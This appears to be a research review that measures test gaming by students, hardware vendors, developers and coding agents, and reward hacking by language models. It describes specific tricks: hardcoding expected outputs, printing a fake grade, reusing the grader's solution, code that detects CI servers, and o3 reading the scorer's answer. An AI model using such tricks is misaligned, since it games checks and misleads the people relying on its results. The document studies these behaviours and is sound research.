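The 66 hardcoded submissions are 2.0% of all 3,344 and 11.6% of the 570 inspected. The true rate most likely lies between the two. The lower figure assumes that none of the uninspected submissions were hardcoded, and the higher one is probably too high because Kratzke chose the sample largely for looking suspicious. The random submissions could have given a better estimate, but the published table combines them with the suspicious ones. Kratzke warns against drawing any conclusions about frequency from these counts, and I would treat even this range as rough.

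Kratzke also estimates that about 15% of students exploited the autograder in some way. The rate per submission could be much lower, because a student who hardcodes one difficult exercise may solve the others properly.

The rarer tricks resemble some things models do. If a student misspelled a function's name, the compiler's error message showed that the grader compared the function with `Solution.countChar`. The student could then submit a program that called `Solution.countChar`, so the grader compared its own answer with itself. In METR's evaluation, o3 did much the same when it took the correct answer from the scorer's memory. Two students went further and printed a line that the autograder would interpret as a grade. In Kratzke's example, the program prints a grade of 100 and exits before any test can contradict it.

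Limiting the number of return statements doesn't stop hardcoding, because students can combine several tested inputs into one long condition. Kratzke recommends basing a substantial share of the marks on randomly generated tests, because students can't copy their expected outputs into the code.

In a C programming course at the University of Auckland, the instructors' tests made one kind of hardcoding easy. In *Automating Autograding*, Alkafaween, Albluwi and Denny (2024) started with 33,749 submissions to 26 exercises and re-tested those that compiled, using tests written by GPT-4. They reviewed every submission on which the two sets of tests disagreed. Excluding ambiguous cases, 8,595 submissions were wrong. The instructors' tests had accepted 1,260 of these, which is 14.6% of the wrong submissions and 6.8% of all accepted submissions.

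Most of these mistakes look innocent. One exercise, which asked students to reverse the digits of a number, accounts for 789 of the 1,260. The students' functions failed on inputs such as 0 and 1000, which the instructors had not tested.

Another exercise asked for a function that finds a given number in a grid. The instructors tested it only with −1, so they accepted functions that always searched for −1. This exercise had 83 false passes, but the paper does not report how many had this fault. Even if all 83 did, they would make up 8.8% of the compiling submissions for that exercise and 0.3% of those for the whole course. The students also may not have meant to cheat, since a beginner who sees −1 in every example might think that finding −1 is the task.

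One student's program checked for palindromes, words that read the same in both directions, by adding up the character codes in each half of the word and comparing the totals. It accepts every palindrome but also accepts "abab". The program failed the instructors' tests but passed GPT-4's. We can't tell from the code whether the student considered this a clever solution or knew it was flawed.

### Other ways to game a grader

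Studies of "gaming" in programming courses often measure something other than hardcoding. EdSurge's *Online Students are (Mostly) Honest Students, New Study Finds* (2016) reports on 533 students who did short homework exercises in zyBooks, a digital textbook that let them view the answers. About 1% looked at the correct answer before submitting their own. That is surprisingly low, but it doesn't show what students do when they are stuck on a harder exercise.

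Some researchers have treated frequent resubmission as a sign of gaming. Hao, Wilson and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating the Essential of Meaningful Automated Formative Feedback for Programming Assignments*, tested this interpretation by giving 46 students different kinds of feedback. One group learned only what each test checked and whether it had failed. A second group also saw the expected and actual outputs, and a third saw all of this plus hints. The first group resubmitted most often but did worst, averaging 70 out of 100 on the first assignment, while the other two each averaged about 95. Hao and colleagues concluded that the students in the first group were probably confused rather than trying to exploit the system.

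The experiment also shows a drawback of hiding test outputs. Hiding them makes hardcoding harder, but students who can't see how their output differs from the correct one may learn less from the feedback.

### Code Hunt, a game made of tests

Code Hunt, a programming game from Microsoft Research, seems designed to tempt players into hardcoding. Microsoft says players get no specification, only a few test inputs and outputs. From these they have to work out what a secret program does and write one that does the same. More than 350,000 people had played it by August 2016.

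In *Code Hunt*, Tillmann, Bishop and colleagues explain why players can't beat the game by writing a separate line for each test case on the screen. A tool called Pex combines the player's program with the secret one and searches for inputs on which they differ. If the player adds a line that returns 9 when the input is 3, Pex can look for inputs that don't reach that line. The game shows only some of the tests it generates, so matching the visible ones isn't enough. The scoring also favours short programs.

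Players can still write case-by-case answers along the way, and contest data might show how often they do. Microsoft released about 13,000 programs from a 48-hour student contest in 2014, in which 259 people attempted 24 puzzles. In *Preliminary Analysis of Code Hunt Data Set from a Contest*, McCauley, Nsiah-Ababio and colleagues counted how many players completed each puzzle and how many attempts they made, but did not classify the programs by how they worked.

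The number of attempts a player makes is a poor proxy for special-casing. *Code Hunt*, a separate paper by Bishop, Horspool and colleagues about the contests, reports that 2,353 players in another contest averaged 41.0 attempts per level, while the top 350 averaged 7.6. Some players may have been adding one case at a time, but submitting a program is also the only way to get more clues, so a player might submit dozens of times just to see more examples.

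Puzzle 3 in the released data offers slight evidence of how readily people special-case. Its secret program combines three true-or-false values with two logical operators, so there are only eight possible inputs. A player could solve it completely by writing down the correct answer for each, though this would look like hardcoding. Only about 40% of the players completed the puzzle. Many of the others either didn't think of listing the cases or didn't want to, which suggests that not everyone tries case-by-case answers first.

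Researchers could count these answers by searching the 13,000 programs for conditions that compare an input with a fixed value and return another fixed value. They could then report, for each puzzle, the share of players whose later versions added more of these conditions. Puzzles with very few possible inputs would need separate treatment.

A search like this would also need human review. The secret solution to Puzzle 7, which averages a list of numbers, checks whether the list is exactly 13, −5 and 7, but the check doesn't change the result. The designers included the check so that Pex would generate that list as a test.

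### Companies that optimise for the benchmark

Companies can see the tests in commercial benchmarks in advance, and a better score can help sell a product. These benchmarks usually measure speed, so a company can special-case one without producing any wrong answers.

In 2003, Futuremark, the maker of the graphics benchmark 3DMark03, investigated Nvidia's driver, the software that lets a computer use the company's graphics cards. The benchmark plays animated scenes in which the camera always follows the same path. Futuremark found that the driver recognised the benchmark and skipped parts of some scenes that the camera would never show. If a tester moved the camera off the path, pieces of the picture were missing. As with the number 383 in the Woodall program, the shortcut worked only for the expected input.

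Futuremark released a version of the benchmark that prevented the driver from recognising it, and Nvidia's scores fell by as much as 24.1%. The overall score of a card from its competitor ATI fell by 1.9%. ATI's driver had also recognised part of the benchmark, but it had rearranged instructions without changing the picture. Futuremark initially called Nvidia's changes cheating. Less than two weeks later, Futuremark and Nvidia described them in a joint statement as application-specific optimisations. The driver's behaviour had not changed, so a study relying on official verdicts could have classified it either way.

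A larger case involved SPEC, an industry consortium whose benchmarks computer makers use to compare processors. In early 2024, SPEC ruled that an Intel compiler contained an optimisation based on advance knowledge of the code and data of one program in the SPEC CPU 2017 suite. The optimisation sped up that program, which converts XML documents into other formats, but would help few others. SPEC's rules allow compilers to optimise the benchmarks, but the methods are supposed to be useful more widely. SPEC attached a notice to more than 2,600 published results and stopped accepting new ones that used the optimisation.

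The 2,600 results benefited from a single optimisation that Intel wrote, and the computer makers who used its compiler may not have known about it. By number of published results, this is probably the largest documented case of special-casing by people, but Intel decided to write the code only once.

SPEC keeps the affected results in its public database, so a researcher could calculate the share that carry such notices for each year and benchmark suite. Grouping the affected results by compiler would give a count closer to the number of decisions to special-case a benchmark. Both figures would include only the optimisations that SPEC had caught.

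## How often does everyday public code silence its own checks, and do coding agents do so more?

Most software is checked only by its own tests and warnings, which the people who write the code can switch off. In 15 large Java projects, about one commit (a saved set of changes) in 130 disabled a test, and popular Python projects contain roughly one instruction to suppress a warning per thousand lines. Many of these have a good reason, but 13% to 34% of the classified cases, depending on the study, left a real problem in place. It is still unclear whether coding agents do this more than people. Agents delete and modify existing tests less often, but those counts don't separate hiding a failure from ordinary maintenance.

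### Disabled tests

A Java programmer can disable a test by adding the annotation `@Ignore`, removing the `@Test` that marks it as a test, or commenting out the whole test. The test stays in the file but no longer runs. In *How Disabled Tests Manifest in Test Maintainability Challenges?*, Kim, Yang and colleagues (2021) searched for such changes in 15 popular open-source systems, including Hadoop and Kafka, from January 2015 to January 2020. They found 3,111 of them, in 949 of about 122,000 commits. They found slightly fewer changes, 2,615, that tidied test code in common ways, such as renaming a test or changing a parameter's type.

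This is a count of changes, so it doesn't give the share of tests that were disabled at any one time. It also misses cases where a programmer comments out only the failing assertion, because Kim and colleagues' tool still treats the test as active.

At the end of the five years, 41% of the 3,017 tracked tests were still disabled. Developers had re-enabled 30% and deleted 28%. They re-enabled tests after a median of 39 days and deleted them after a median of 92 days. The tests that stayed off had been off for a median of 793 days. These look like medians of project averages, so individual tests probably varied much more.

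Kim and colleagues then read the commit messages, code comments and bug reports for a sample of the tests. They sorted 327 by the developer's reason:

| Reason for disabling the test | Tests |
|---|---|
| Developers were still fixing the bug | 81 |
| The test was flaky, passing or failing unpredictably | 42 |
| Developers had decided not to fix the bug | 7 |
| The test was slow or incompatible with a library | 3 |
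| A feature was unfinished, on its way out or under reorganisation | 78 |
| Someone had to run the test by hand, for example because it needed a secret key | 38 |
| An outside library caused trouble | 21 |
| The test was redundant, obsolete or badly designed, or disabled by mistake | 25 |
| Unknown | 32 |

Developers disabled only seven of these tests (2%) because of a bug that nobody meant to fix. They disabled another 81 temporarily while working on a bug. If those count too, 27% of the disabled tests hid a real fault.

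Forgetting to re-enable tests seems to be a bigger problem than concealing bugs. Of the tests that developers disabled because of a failure, they re-enabled only 31% after the fix. Kim and colleagues also sampled 141 tests that were still disabled and found that the underlying issue was already fixed for 68% of them. These tests no longer hide a known bug, but they can't catch the bug if it returns.

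### Suppressed warnings

A static analyser reads code without running it and warns about likely mistakes, from unclear names to security holes. Programmers can silence a warning with a comment such as `# pylint: disable=invalid-name`, which works in Pylint, a popular analyser for Python. *An Empirical Study of Suppressed Static Analysis Warnings* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) counted 7,357 of these suppressions in 46 widely used Python projects with 6.7 million lines of code.

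Few projects were close to the average of 1.1 suppressions per thousand lines. Salt alone had 3,200 of the suppressions, and 14 projects had none. The count leaves out filters in configuration files, which can switch off a type of warning for a whole project. More than half of the projects had such filters.

However, in the ten projects that Hu and colleagues studied in detail, 952 of 1,873 suppressions (50.8%) no longer silenced any warning. In some cases, a developer had fixed the code but left the comment behind, and in 99 others, Pylint had renamed the warning. Counting the comments therefore overstates how many suppressions are in use, although a single one can hide many warnings.

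A suppression can also hide more than its author intended. One comment at the top of a file silenced three warnings at first. Later changes to the file triggered 56 more, all at least 264 lines below the comment, and the developers saw none of them. Hu and colleagues found 59 suppressions that had come to hide additional warnings in this way. Many suppressions last less than a year, but some in the yapf project were still there after more than eight years.

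Liargkovas, Panourgia and Spinellis (*Quieting the Static*, 2023) studied 1,425 Java projects that used the analyser FindBugs or its successor SpotBugs. They found filter files that excluded specific warnings in 168 projects and suppressions in the code itself in 91. Twenty projects had both, so about 17% had at least one. Hu and colleagues found suppressions in 70% of their Python projects, even without counting filter files. Their sample is much smaller and limited to very popular projects, so the gap may have little to do with the languages. Neither study would count projects that ignore warnings without suppressing them.

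Programmers can also silence type checks. In TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with types, declaring a value as `any` stops the compiler from checking how the program uses it. Bogner and Merkel (2022), in *To Type or Not to Type?*, measured the use of `any` in 305 TypeScript projects on GitHub. Projects that used `any` more often tended to have worse code quality, but the correlations were weak (0.17 to 0.26), and the use of `any` did not correlate significantly with how prone the projects were to bugs. Frequent use of `any` is therefore poor evidence that a project has hidden faults.

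### Justified suppressions and hidden problems

Hu and colleagues attribute 34% of suppressions to false positives, while Liargkovas and colleagues attribute only 4–5% to them. Much of the difference probably comes from how they define the term. Liargkovas and colleagues count a false positive only when the analyser misreads the code. If it correctly recognises a pattern but wrongly assumes the pattern is a problem, they call this a wrong tool assumption, which accounts for another 34–40% of their cases.

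Hu and colleagues' figure also combines professional and student work. More than half of the warnings they classified came from Java and JavaScript projects by students, who had to justify every warning they didn't fix. In the Python projects, 31% of the 206 suppressed warnings were false alarms. Developers suppressed another 35% because they preferred different coding conventions. For 13%, they accepted the warning but thought the fix wasn't worth the effort or could wait.

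The table puts the categories from the three studies side by side. The grouping is approximate and leaves out reasons such as style preferences and automatically generated code.

| What developers silenced | Cases | Check was wrong or unreliable | Real problem left in place | Reason unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java tests (Kim and colleagues) | 327 | 13% | 27% | 10% |
| Java warnings, filter files (Liargkovas and colleagues) | 368 | 45% | 27% | 0% |
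| Java warnings, in the code (Liargkovas and colleagues) | 340 | 38% | 34% | 0% |
| Python warnings (Hu and colleagues) | 206 | 31% | 13% | 11% |

A "real problem" is more serious in the first row than in the others, because a failing test usually means that the program does something wrong, while a correct warning may only concern style or a missing description. The zeros for unknown reasons may be misleading, because Liargkovas and colleagues inferred each reason from the code and had no category for cases they couldn't explain. Hu and colleagues had such a category and also wrote to 35 developers, 11 of whom replied.

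### Swallowed errors and builds that ignore failures

When something goes wrong, a running program usually raises an exception, which stops the program unless its code catches the exception and handles it. A programmer can also catch an exception and do nothing, which hides the error. One of the student programs in Hu and colleagues' study comes close to this. It fetches a list of events from a database and replies "No Events!" if the query fails for any reason, so a user can't tell a failed query from an empty calendar.

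Pylint warns when code catches almost every kind of exception instead of the specific one the programmer expects. Such warnings account for 1,356 of the Python suppressions (18.4%), or about one per 5,000 lines. This is only a rough proxy for swallowed errors, because such code may record the error and shut the program down safely. Hu and colleagues didn't check what the code did after catching an exception.

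Developers can also let an automated build continue after one of its steps fails. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) describes a build that failed because an agent's setup for a linter, a tool that checks style and common mistakes, didn't work with a newer version of the programming language Go. A revision updated the linter, reduced the number of checks and let the build continue even if the linter still reported problems. The update fixed the cause, and the other two changes suppressed the check. It isn't clear who wrote the revision, since Claude co-wrote the revisions to 88 of the 214 revised pull requests in the study.

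### Code that recognises a test

In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only while a test was running. Programmers soon published joke packages that imitated this. The JavaScript package volkswagen makes failing tests pass when it detects a continuous integration server, which runs a project's tests automatically after each change. Those tests still fail on the programmer's own computer. phpunit-vw and pytest-vw do the same for PHP and Python.

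Detecting the server is easy because most of these services set an environment variable, often called `CI`, that any program can read. Programs also read it for legitimate reasons, such as skipping a test that needs a graphics card the server doesn't have. Nvidia's commercial driver similarly detected when it was running a benchmark, in order to skip work.

The joke packages are public, so a pretrained model could well have learned from them, though this doesn't show that any particular model did. Ordinary code that checks for `CI` is far more common. A model could learn to recognise a test server from that code alone, and returning a different answer there would be only a small further step.

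### Pull requests by agents and people

Developers usually propose changes to a shared project in a pull request, which the maintainers can merge into the code or reject. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) contains 932,791 pull requests by five coding agents: OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. The pull requests come from 116,211 GitHub repositories, and the collection ends on 1 August 2025. For the 33,596 pull requests in repositories with more than 100 stars (GitHub's version of a bookmark), the dataset also includes reviews and the changes to each file.

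AIDev is much less useful for comparisons with people, because it has only 6,618 human pull requests, all from repositories with at least 500 stars. Milanese, Vitale and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Agent versus Human Pull Requests*, applied the same star minimum to agent pull requests and kept only four programming languages. This left 6,582 pull requests with agent involvement and 3,122 without. The two groups changed tests about equally often, in 42.9% of pull requests with agent involvement and 40.0% of those without.

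They then read a sample of the pull requests that changed tests, 339 from the agent group and 294 from the human group. The table covers the pull requests that changed both tests and the program itself, as a share of the whole sample.

| Change to test files | With an agent | People only | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added | 232 (68.4%) | 161 (54.8%) | 1.79 |
| Modified | 70 (20.6%) | 128 (43.5%) | 0.34 |
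| Deleted | 3 (0.9%) | 14 (4.8%) | 0.18 |

The odds of an event are the number of cases where it happened divided by the number where it didn't. For added tests, the odds are 232/107 with an agent and 161/133 without, and dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 1.79. The odds ratio for deletions is large but comes from only 17 pull requests. Among those that changed only tests, the order was reversed, with three deletions in the agent group and one in the human group.

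The paper also counts ignored tests, which would be the most direct comparison of check suppression. But the agents' figures for ignored tests are identical to those for an unrelated measure, to three decimal places. One set is almost certainly a copying error, so the comparison is unusable.

*Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study that avoids some of these problems. It covers 114,134 merged pull requests from 391 Java repositories, 18,375 of them with agent involvement. Every repository had at least ten pull requests with agent involvement and ten without, so the researchers could compare agents with people in the same project and adjust for the size of the change.

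Across all the repositories together, the two groups changed tests almost equally often (60.1% and 59.4%). Within a repository, the odds of a test change were 1.65 times higher for pull requests with an agent. This difference does not appear in the pooled comparison because projects differ both in how much they test and in how much they use agents.

The general pattern from the first study held up. Pull requests with an agent were more likely than others to add tests (odds ratio 1.50 to 1.58) and less likely to modify them (0.70 to 0.76) or delete them (0.51 to 0.77), with each ratio depending on what else the pull request changed. When they modified tests, they were more likely to add assertions (odds ratio 1.31). Adding an assertion makes a test stricter, though the same pull request can loosen another assertion.

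### Why fewer deletions don't settle the question

Most test deletions have nothing to do with tampering. Milanese and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Pinto and colleagues, which found that when developers delete a failing test, the usual reason is that the code it tested no longer exists. If agents do less of this cleanup, they will delete fewer tests no matter how honest they are, so a lower deletion rate doesn't show that they tamper with tests less than people do.

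Some evidence suggests that coding agents silence checks less than people do. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) compared 24,014 merged pull requests by agents with 5,081 by people. The human ones touched more files and deleted more lines of all kinds. In a random pair of one human and one agent pull request, the chance that the human one deletes more lines is about 45 percentage points higher than the chance that the agent one does.

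Agents in these projects may also have little reason to disable a test. Dipongkor and colleagues (2026) found in *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* that no existing test ran any of the changed lines in 64.8% of agents' Python pull requests. A mistake in those lines would rarely make an existing test fail.

New tests can be weak too. In a test, a mock stands in for a real component, such as a database or payment service, and returns prepared answers. If those answers don't match what the real component does, the test can pass while the program is broken. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) reports that 36% of agents' test commits add mocks, compared with 26% of other test commits, or 28% in the same repositories. Mocks are a normal tool, so the eight-point difference doesn't mean that agents are cheating. But some developers object to them, and the browser-use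 project's instructions for Claude include "Never mock anything in tests, always use real objects".

### What merged pull requests leave out

Both Ogenrwot and Businge's study and the larger one by Milanese and colleagues include only merged pull requests. If reviewers reject the ones that disable tests, the merged ones will make suppression look rarer than it was. Suppose 5% of submitted pull requests suppress a check, and reviewers merge 20% of these but 80% of the rest. The share among merged pull requests is then

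0.05 × 0.2 / (0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.8) = 1.3%.

Reviewers may also treat agents and people differently. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) identifies seven reasons for rejection that appeared only for agents, including a lack of confidence in AI-generated code. If reviewers are stricter with agents, agents could suppress checks more often than people in the code they submit but less often in the code that gets merged.

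It is hard to tell how strict the reviewers are. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), 288 of 364 merged pull requests by agents (79.1%) showed no sign that a reviewer had asked for changes or made any. Reviewers visibly intervened in only one of Codex's 167 merged pull requests, but in 29 of Copilot's 49. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found recorded reviews for 71% of agents' pull requests, but 58% of those were reviewed only by other agents. About 30% of all the pull requests therefore had a recorded human review.

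These figures may understate how much reviewers filter, because reviewers can read code without leaving a comment. The person using the agent may also throw away bad work before opening a pull request. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) also has uneven review records, which cover 51.2% of Copilot's pull requests but only 5.4% of Codex's.

Milanese and colleagues compared the code just before each merge with the code just after it, so their comparison misses any test that an agent disabled in one commit and a person restored in the next. People and agents also often work on the same pull request, and the comparison doesn't show which of them made a change. Some pull requests in the human group probably had help from an agent that left no trace, which would make the two groups look more alike than they are.

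AIDev itself includes rejected pull requests, so researchers could make a more direct count by searching its recorded changes for new `@Ignore` annotations, suppressed warnings and deleted assertions, then comparing the rates in merged and rejected pull requests. AIDev lacks these detailed changes for human pull requests, but Ogenrwot and Businge downloaded them from GitHub. People would still have to read a sample of the matches to separate flaky tests and obsolete code from hidden faults. The count would also miss anything an agent tried and undid before its first commit. Laboratory experiments can catch this because they record the whole session.

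## How often do pretrained models hardcode the tests they are shown?

Pretrained models seem to hardcode test answers rarely, but no one has published a count. Austin and colleagues reported in 2021 that their models did it "very occasionally". Most later studies used models that had also been instruction-tuned. Several of these studies counted every wrong program that passed its tests, so their rates, between about 13% and 36%, don't measure hardcoding alone.

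### The evidence from 2021

Austin and colleagues tested models with between 244 million and 137 billion parameters on 500 problems from MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises they had commissioned. Each model wrote 80 programs per problem, or 40,000 in all. The prompt contained a few solved exercises, followed by the new task and its three test assertions.

The Woodall problem, where a model returned True only for 383, is easy to hardcode. Only one of its three assertions expects True, so a single comparison satisfies all of them, whereas hardcoding a sorting exercise would mean copying out several whole lists. The prompt also mentions Woodall numbers without defining them, so a model that hasn't learned the definition has little information besides the assertions.

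"Very occasionally" could mean 4 or 400 programs in 40,000. Another experiment gives a rough upper limit on how often the model hardcoded. A hardcoded program passes every assertion in the prompt but will usually fail any that the researchers left out. If the model relied on hardcoding, its success rate should rise sharply when the prompt contains all three assertions instead of one.

| Assertions in the prompt | Problems solved by at least one program | Programs that passed |
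|---|---|---|
| 0 (function name only) | 43.2% | 10.2% |
| 1 | 55.2% | 15.3% |
| 2 | 59.0% | 15.1% |
| 3 | 58.4% | 16.8% |

The model solved 16 more of the 500 problems (3.2 percentage points) when shown three assertions instead of one, according to a table in Austin and colleagues. Their text gives the difference as three problems, but they probably meant three percentage points. The share of programs that passed rose by 1.5 percentage points. Even if hardcoding caused that whole increase, hardcoded programs would make up only about 9% of those that passed. The true share is probably much smaller, because extra assertions also help to explain the task. The 9% limit is approximate, since a hardcoded program can pass an unseen assertion by luck and the results vary a little between runs.

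The researchers also wrote harder tests for 50 of the 500 problems. The model had solved 33 of the 50 under the original tests, but only 29 under the harder ones. The difference, four of the 33, is the paper's 12% figure, which is easy to mistake for a hardcoding rate.

Those four problems may not involve any hardcoding. One of the paper's examples of weak tests is the exercise on removing the first and last occurrence of a character, where every program implemented the same misreading of the task. The 12% could also miss some hardcoding, because it counts problems rather than programs. A problem stayed solved if any of its 80 programs passed the harder tests, even if the other 79 contained answers copied from the prompt. With only 33 problems, the 95% interval runs from about 3% to 28%.

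### Code that fits only the example

*Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code* (Tambon, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2024) provides the nearest thing to a count of hardcoding by early code models. It covers programs written by three models, CodeGen, PanGu-Coder and Codex (OpenAI's early code model, not the later agent of the same name). The prompts contained no tests, only the start of a real Python function and its docstring, a comment that describes what the function does and sometimes includes an example.

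The researchers read 333 programs that had failed their tests and labelled the faults. One label, "prompt-biased code", covers programs that rely too heavily on an example or a particular term in the prompt. In one case, the function had to list each corner of a polygon with its two neighbours. The docstring's example was a polygon with four corners, A to D. Codex wrote a function that always returns four groups of three corners, which is wrong for any polygon with more or fewer corners.

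| Model | Share of fault labels that were "prompt-biased" | Labels, calculated from the percentages |
|---|---|---|
| CodeGen | 8.1% | 16 of 197 |
| Codex | 7.2% | 11 of 153 |
| PanGu-Coder | 3.6% | 5 of 141 |

Some programs had several faults, so these are shares of labels rather than programs. The 32 labels would cover at most 9.6% of the 333 failing programs, and a smaller share of everything the models wrote, since many programs passed. The label is also broader than hardcoding. For example, Codex's polygon function computes an answer from its input, though only for one shape. On the other hand, the sample leaves out any program that copied an example and passed because the hidden tests used the same one.

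### Asking a model to hardcode

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) asked models for hardcoded answers. They mainly wanted to test a training method, but they first measured how the models behaved without it. One of the models was Qwen 2 7B base, a pretrained model with about 7 billion parameters. The prompt included an MBPP problem and one of its three assertions, but not the other two. They counted a program as reward hacking if it passed the visible assertion but failed the hidden ones.

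The pretrained model did not reward hack with any of the four prompt additions the researchers tried. The first was an instruction to write code that would pass the visible assertion but fail for any other input. The second was a statement that only passing the test mattered, even if the solution wasn't general. The third was a request for a solution specific to the test, and the fourth was a worked example of a hardcoded program.

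Wichers and colleagues think the requests failed because the model had no instruction tuning. That would explain why the three instructions had no effect, but not why the worked example had none, since a text predictor might be expected to imitate it. One example may be too few. The result also doesn't rule out a low rate of hardcoding. The test problems came from a hand-checked part of MBPP, which Austin and colleagues' paper lists as having 426 problems. Even with one program for each of the 426, the rule of three would allow a true rate of up to 0.7%.

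Mixtral Instruct, an instruction-tuned model in the same study, did hardcode when asked, more often with some wordings than others. The worked example again produced no hardcoding. These results are better evidence of how the model follows instructions than of how often it hardcodes when the prompt doesn't mention it.

A separate paper with the same main title, by Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), tests for unrequested hardcoding. Each prompt describes a programming task and gives a few assertions, and a language model judges whether the answer would work only for those assertions. In the sample task, a function must flag suspicious payments and sort them by risk, but the description doesn't say how to calculate risk. The third assertion requires a $30 payment to rank above an $800 one. To pass without hardcoding, a programmer would have to invent a formula that ranks them this way. As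 with the ambiguous problems in EvilGenie, a high rate on tasks like this might reflect the vague specification as much as the model. Tan and colleagues started from GPT-4.1, which is instruction-tuned.

### Wrong patches that pass

Studies of automated program repair give larger numbers. A repair system takes a program that fails a test and proposes a patch, a small change meant to fix the program. A patch overfits if it passes the available tests but is still wrong.

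Overfitting to tests predates language models. *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* (2019) cites one study in which 73–81% of patches overfitted and another in which 92–98% did. Many early program repair tools made changes more or less blindly and kept whatever passed the tests, so they could overfit without learning anything from human code.

Language models overfit less often, but at least one of their wrong patches clearly special-cased the test. *Aligning the Objective of LLM-based Program Repair* (2024) describes D4C, a system that uses GPT-4. Of the 210 D4C patches that passed the tests, 30 (14%) were wrong. One of these was for a function that checks addresses in a web page. The failing test used an attribute named `src`, and the patch fixed the problem only for attributes with that name. If no other patch special-cased its test, the special-casing rate was 0.5%.

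Results from another benchmark suggest that most such patches don't come from copying. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites an analysis of 251 SWE-bench patches from an agent that also used GPT-4. Of these, 12.75% were wrong but passed the tests. SWE-bench hides its acceptance tests, so the agent couldn't have copied answers from them. The two sets of bugs differ, but the rates are close enough to suggest that weak tests produce many false passes even without copying.

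*Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) compared results on visible and hidden tests. A language model wrote a test from each bug report, and a repair system wrote a patch. With GPT-4o, 176 patches passed the generated test, but 58 (33.0%) of those failed the project's real tests. When GPT-4o was allowed to revise its failed attempts, 22 more patches passed the generated test, but 13 of them failed the real tests, which raised the overall failure rate to 35.9%.

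If GPT-4o had been copying answers from the generated test, hiding the test should have reduced the share of wrong patches. When the researchers told it only whether the test had passed, 12 of 17 new patches were wrong (71%), compared with 13 of 22 (59%) when it could read the test. The samples are too small to show that hiding the test increased the share of wrong patches, but the results don't suggest that copying was the main cause. Ahmed and colleagues did not try to distinguish errors due to narrow patches from those due to weak tests.

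The revision procedure also let GPT-4o change the test, because a generated test may be faulty. It did so in 6 of the 22 successful revisions. When it was given the project's real tests instead, it changed them in 8 of 28. Those tests were presumably sound, but GPT-4o had permission to edit them, so this isn't good evidence of tampering.

For contrast, Cai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?*, examined 812 repairs by three newer models that have had reward training: GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They judged 72.7% of the repairs faulty, including some that passed every test. Most of the faulty repairs look like mistakes, as the paper attributed 45.9% of them to a wrong diagnosis of the cause and 18.5% to an unsuitable way of fixing it.

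### Why a text predictor would hardcode

A pretrained model writes a program one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it gives every possible next token a probability based on the text so far. In the Woodall prompt, that text contains 383 right beside True, so once the model has written `if n ==`, 383 is an obvious way to continue.

Austin and colleagues saw other signs of copying from the prompt. Failed programs often referred to things that appeared only in the solved exercises, such as a data structure one of them had created. The models were also poor at predicting a given program's output, so they couldn't reliably check whether a general solution satisfied an assertion, but they could copy the expected answer without such a check.

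The prompt also suggests who is writing. A page with assertions might come from a textbook, a question-and-answer site or a tutorial on "Fake It", and these authors hardcode at different rates. In a simplified picture, the model's hardcoding rate is an average over the kinds of author who might have written the page:

P(hardcode | prompt) = Σ P(author | prompt) × P(hardcode | author, prompt).

Suppose there is a 1% chance, given the prompt, that the author is demonstrating "Fake It", and that such authors hardcode half the time while all others hardcode 0.1% of the time. The overall rate is then 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001, or about 0.6%. If the prompt looks more like a tutorial and the chance rises to 20%, the overall rate rises to about 10%. Austin and colleagues' prompt opened with "You are an expert Python programmer", which should make more careful authors more likely.

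Tan and colleagues trained a small instruction-tuned model to answer in capital letters when the prompt said "You are Alice" and in Spanish when it said "You are Bob". The model learned both associations, which shows that training text can tie a behaviour to a named author. The experiment doesn't show that pretrained models associate hardcoding with any kind of author.

There is little direct evidence that prompts change how often pretrained models hardcode tests. Austin and colleagues' model solved 60% of problems with the best set of solved exercises in its prompt and far fewer with other sets, but they didn't count the hardcoded programs for each set. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) reports that PanGu-Coder wrote more prompt-biased code when researchers changed the type of prompt, in a comparison of docstrings with descriptions written by people. The survey doesn't mention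 such a change for the other two models.

### "Base" models that aren't

Researchers often use "base" for whatever model an experiment starts from. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) uses it for GPT-4.1 before further training, and so do Tan and colleagues. Khalifa and colleagues use it for models they elsewhere describe as instruction-tuned. Those models almost never hacked the arithmetic task at the start of reward training. Ahmed and colleagues write that they use only "pre-trained LLMs without fine-tuning", but they mean that they didn't fine-tune GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet themselves.

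| Model | Training | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austin and colleagues' models | Pretraining only | Hardcoded programs | "Very occasionally" |
| CodeGen and Codex | Prediction of text and code | Prompt-biased faults in failing programs | 7–8% of labels |
| PanGu-Coder | The same, then training on pairs of descriptions and programs | Prompt-biased faults in failing programs | 3.6% of labels |
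| Qwen 2 7B base | Pretraining only | Hardcoding on request | None |
| Mixtral Instruct | Instruction tuning | Hardcoding on request | Some, depending on wording |
| GPT-4 in D4C | Instruction tuning | Wrong patches among those that passed | 14% |
| GPT-4o | Instruction tuning | Patches that passed a generated test but failed the real ones | 33–36% |

Only the first and fourth rows cover hardcoding by a purely pretrained model. The first has no count, and the fourth covers only what the model did when researchers asked it to hardcode.

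Instruction-tuned models can still serve as a comparison for reward-trained ones if they come from a generation before training on automatically checked rewards became standard. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) uses Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct because they belong to the last such generation. According to the paper, major developers began to include this training by default with DeepSeek-R1 and the models that followed it. A newer "instruct" model may therefore have been trained on coding rewards too.

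### Do newer pretrained models still reflect human habits?

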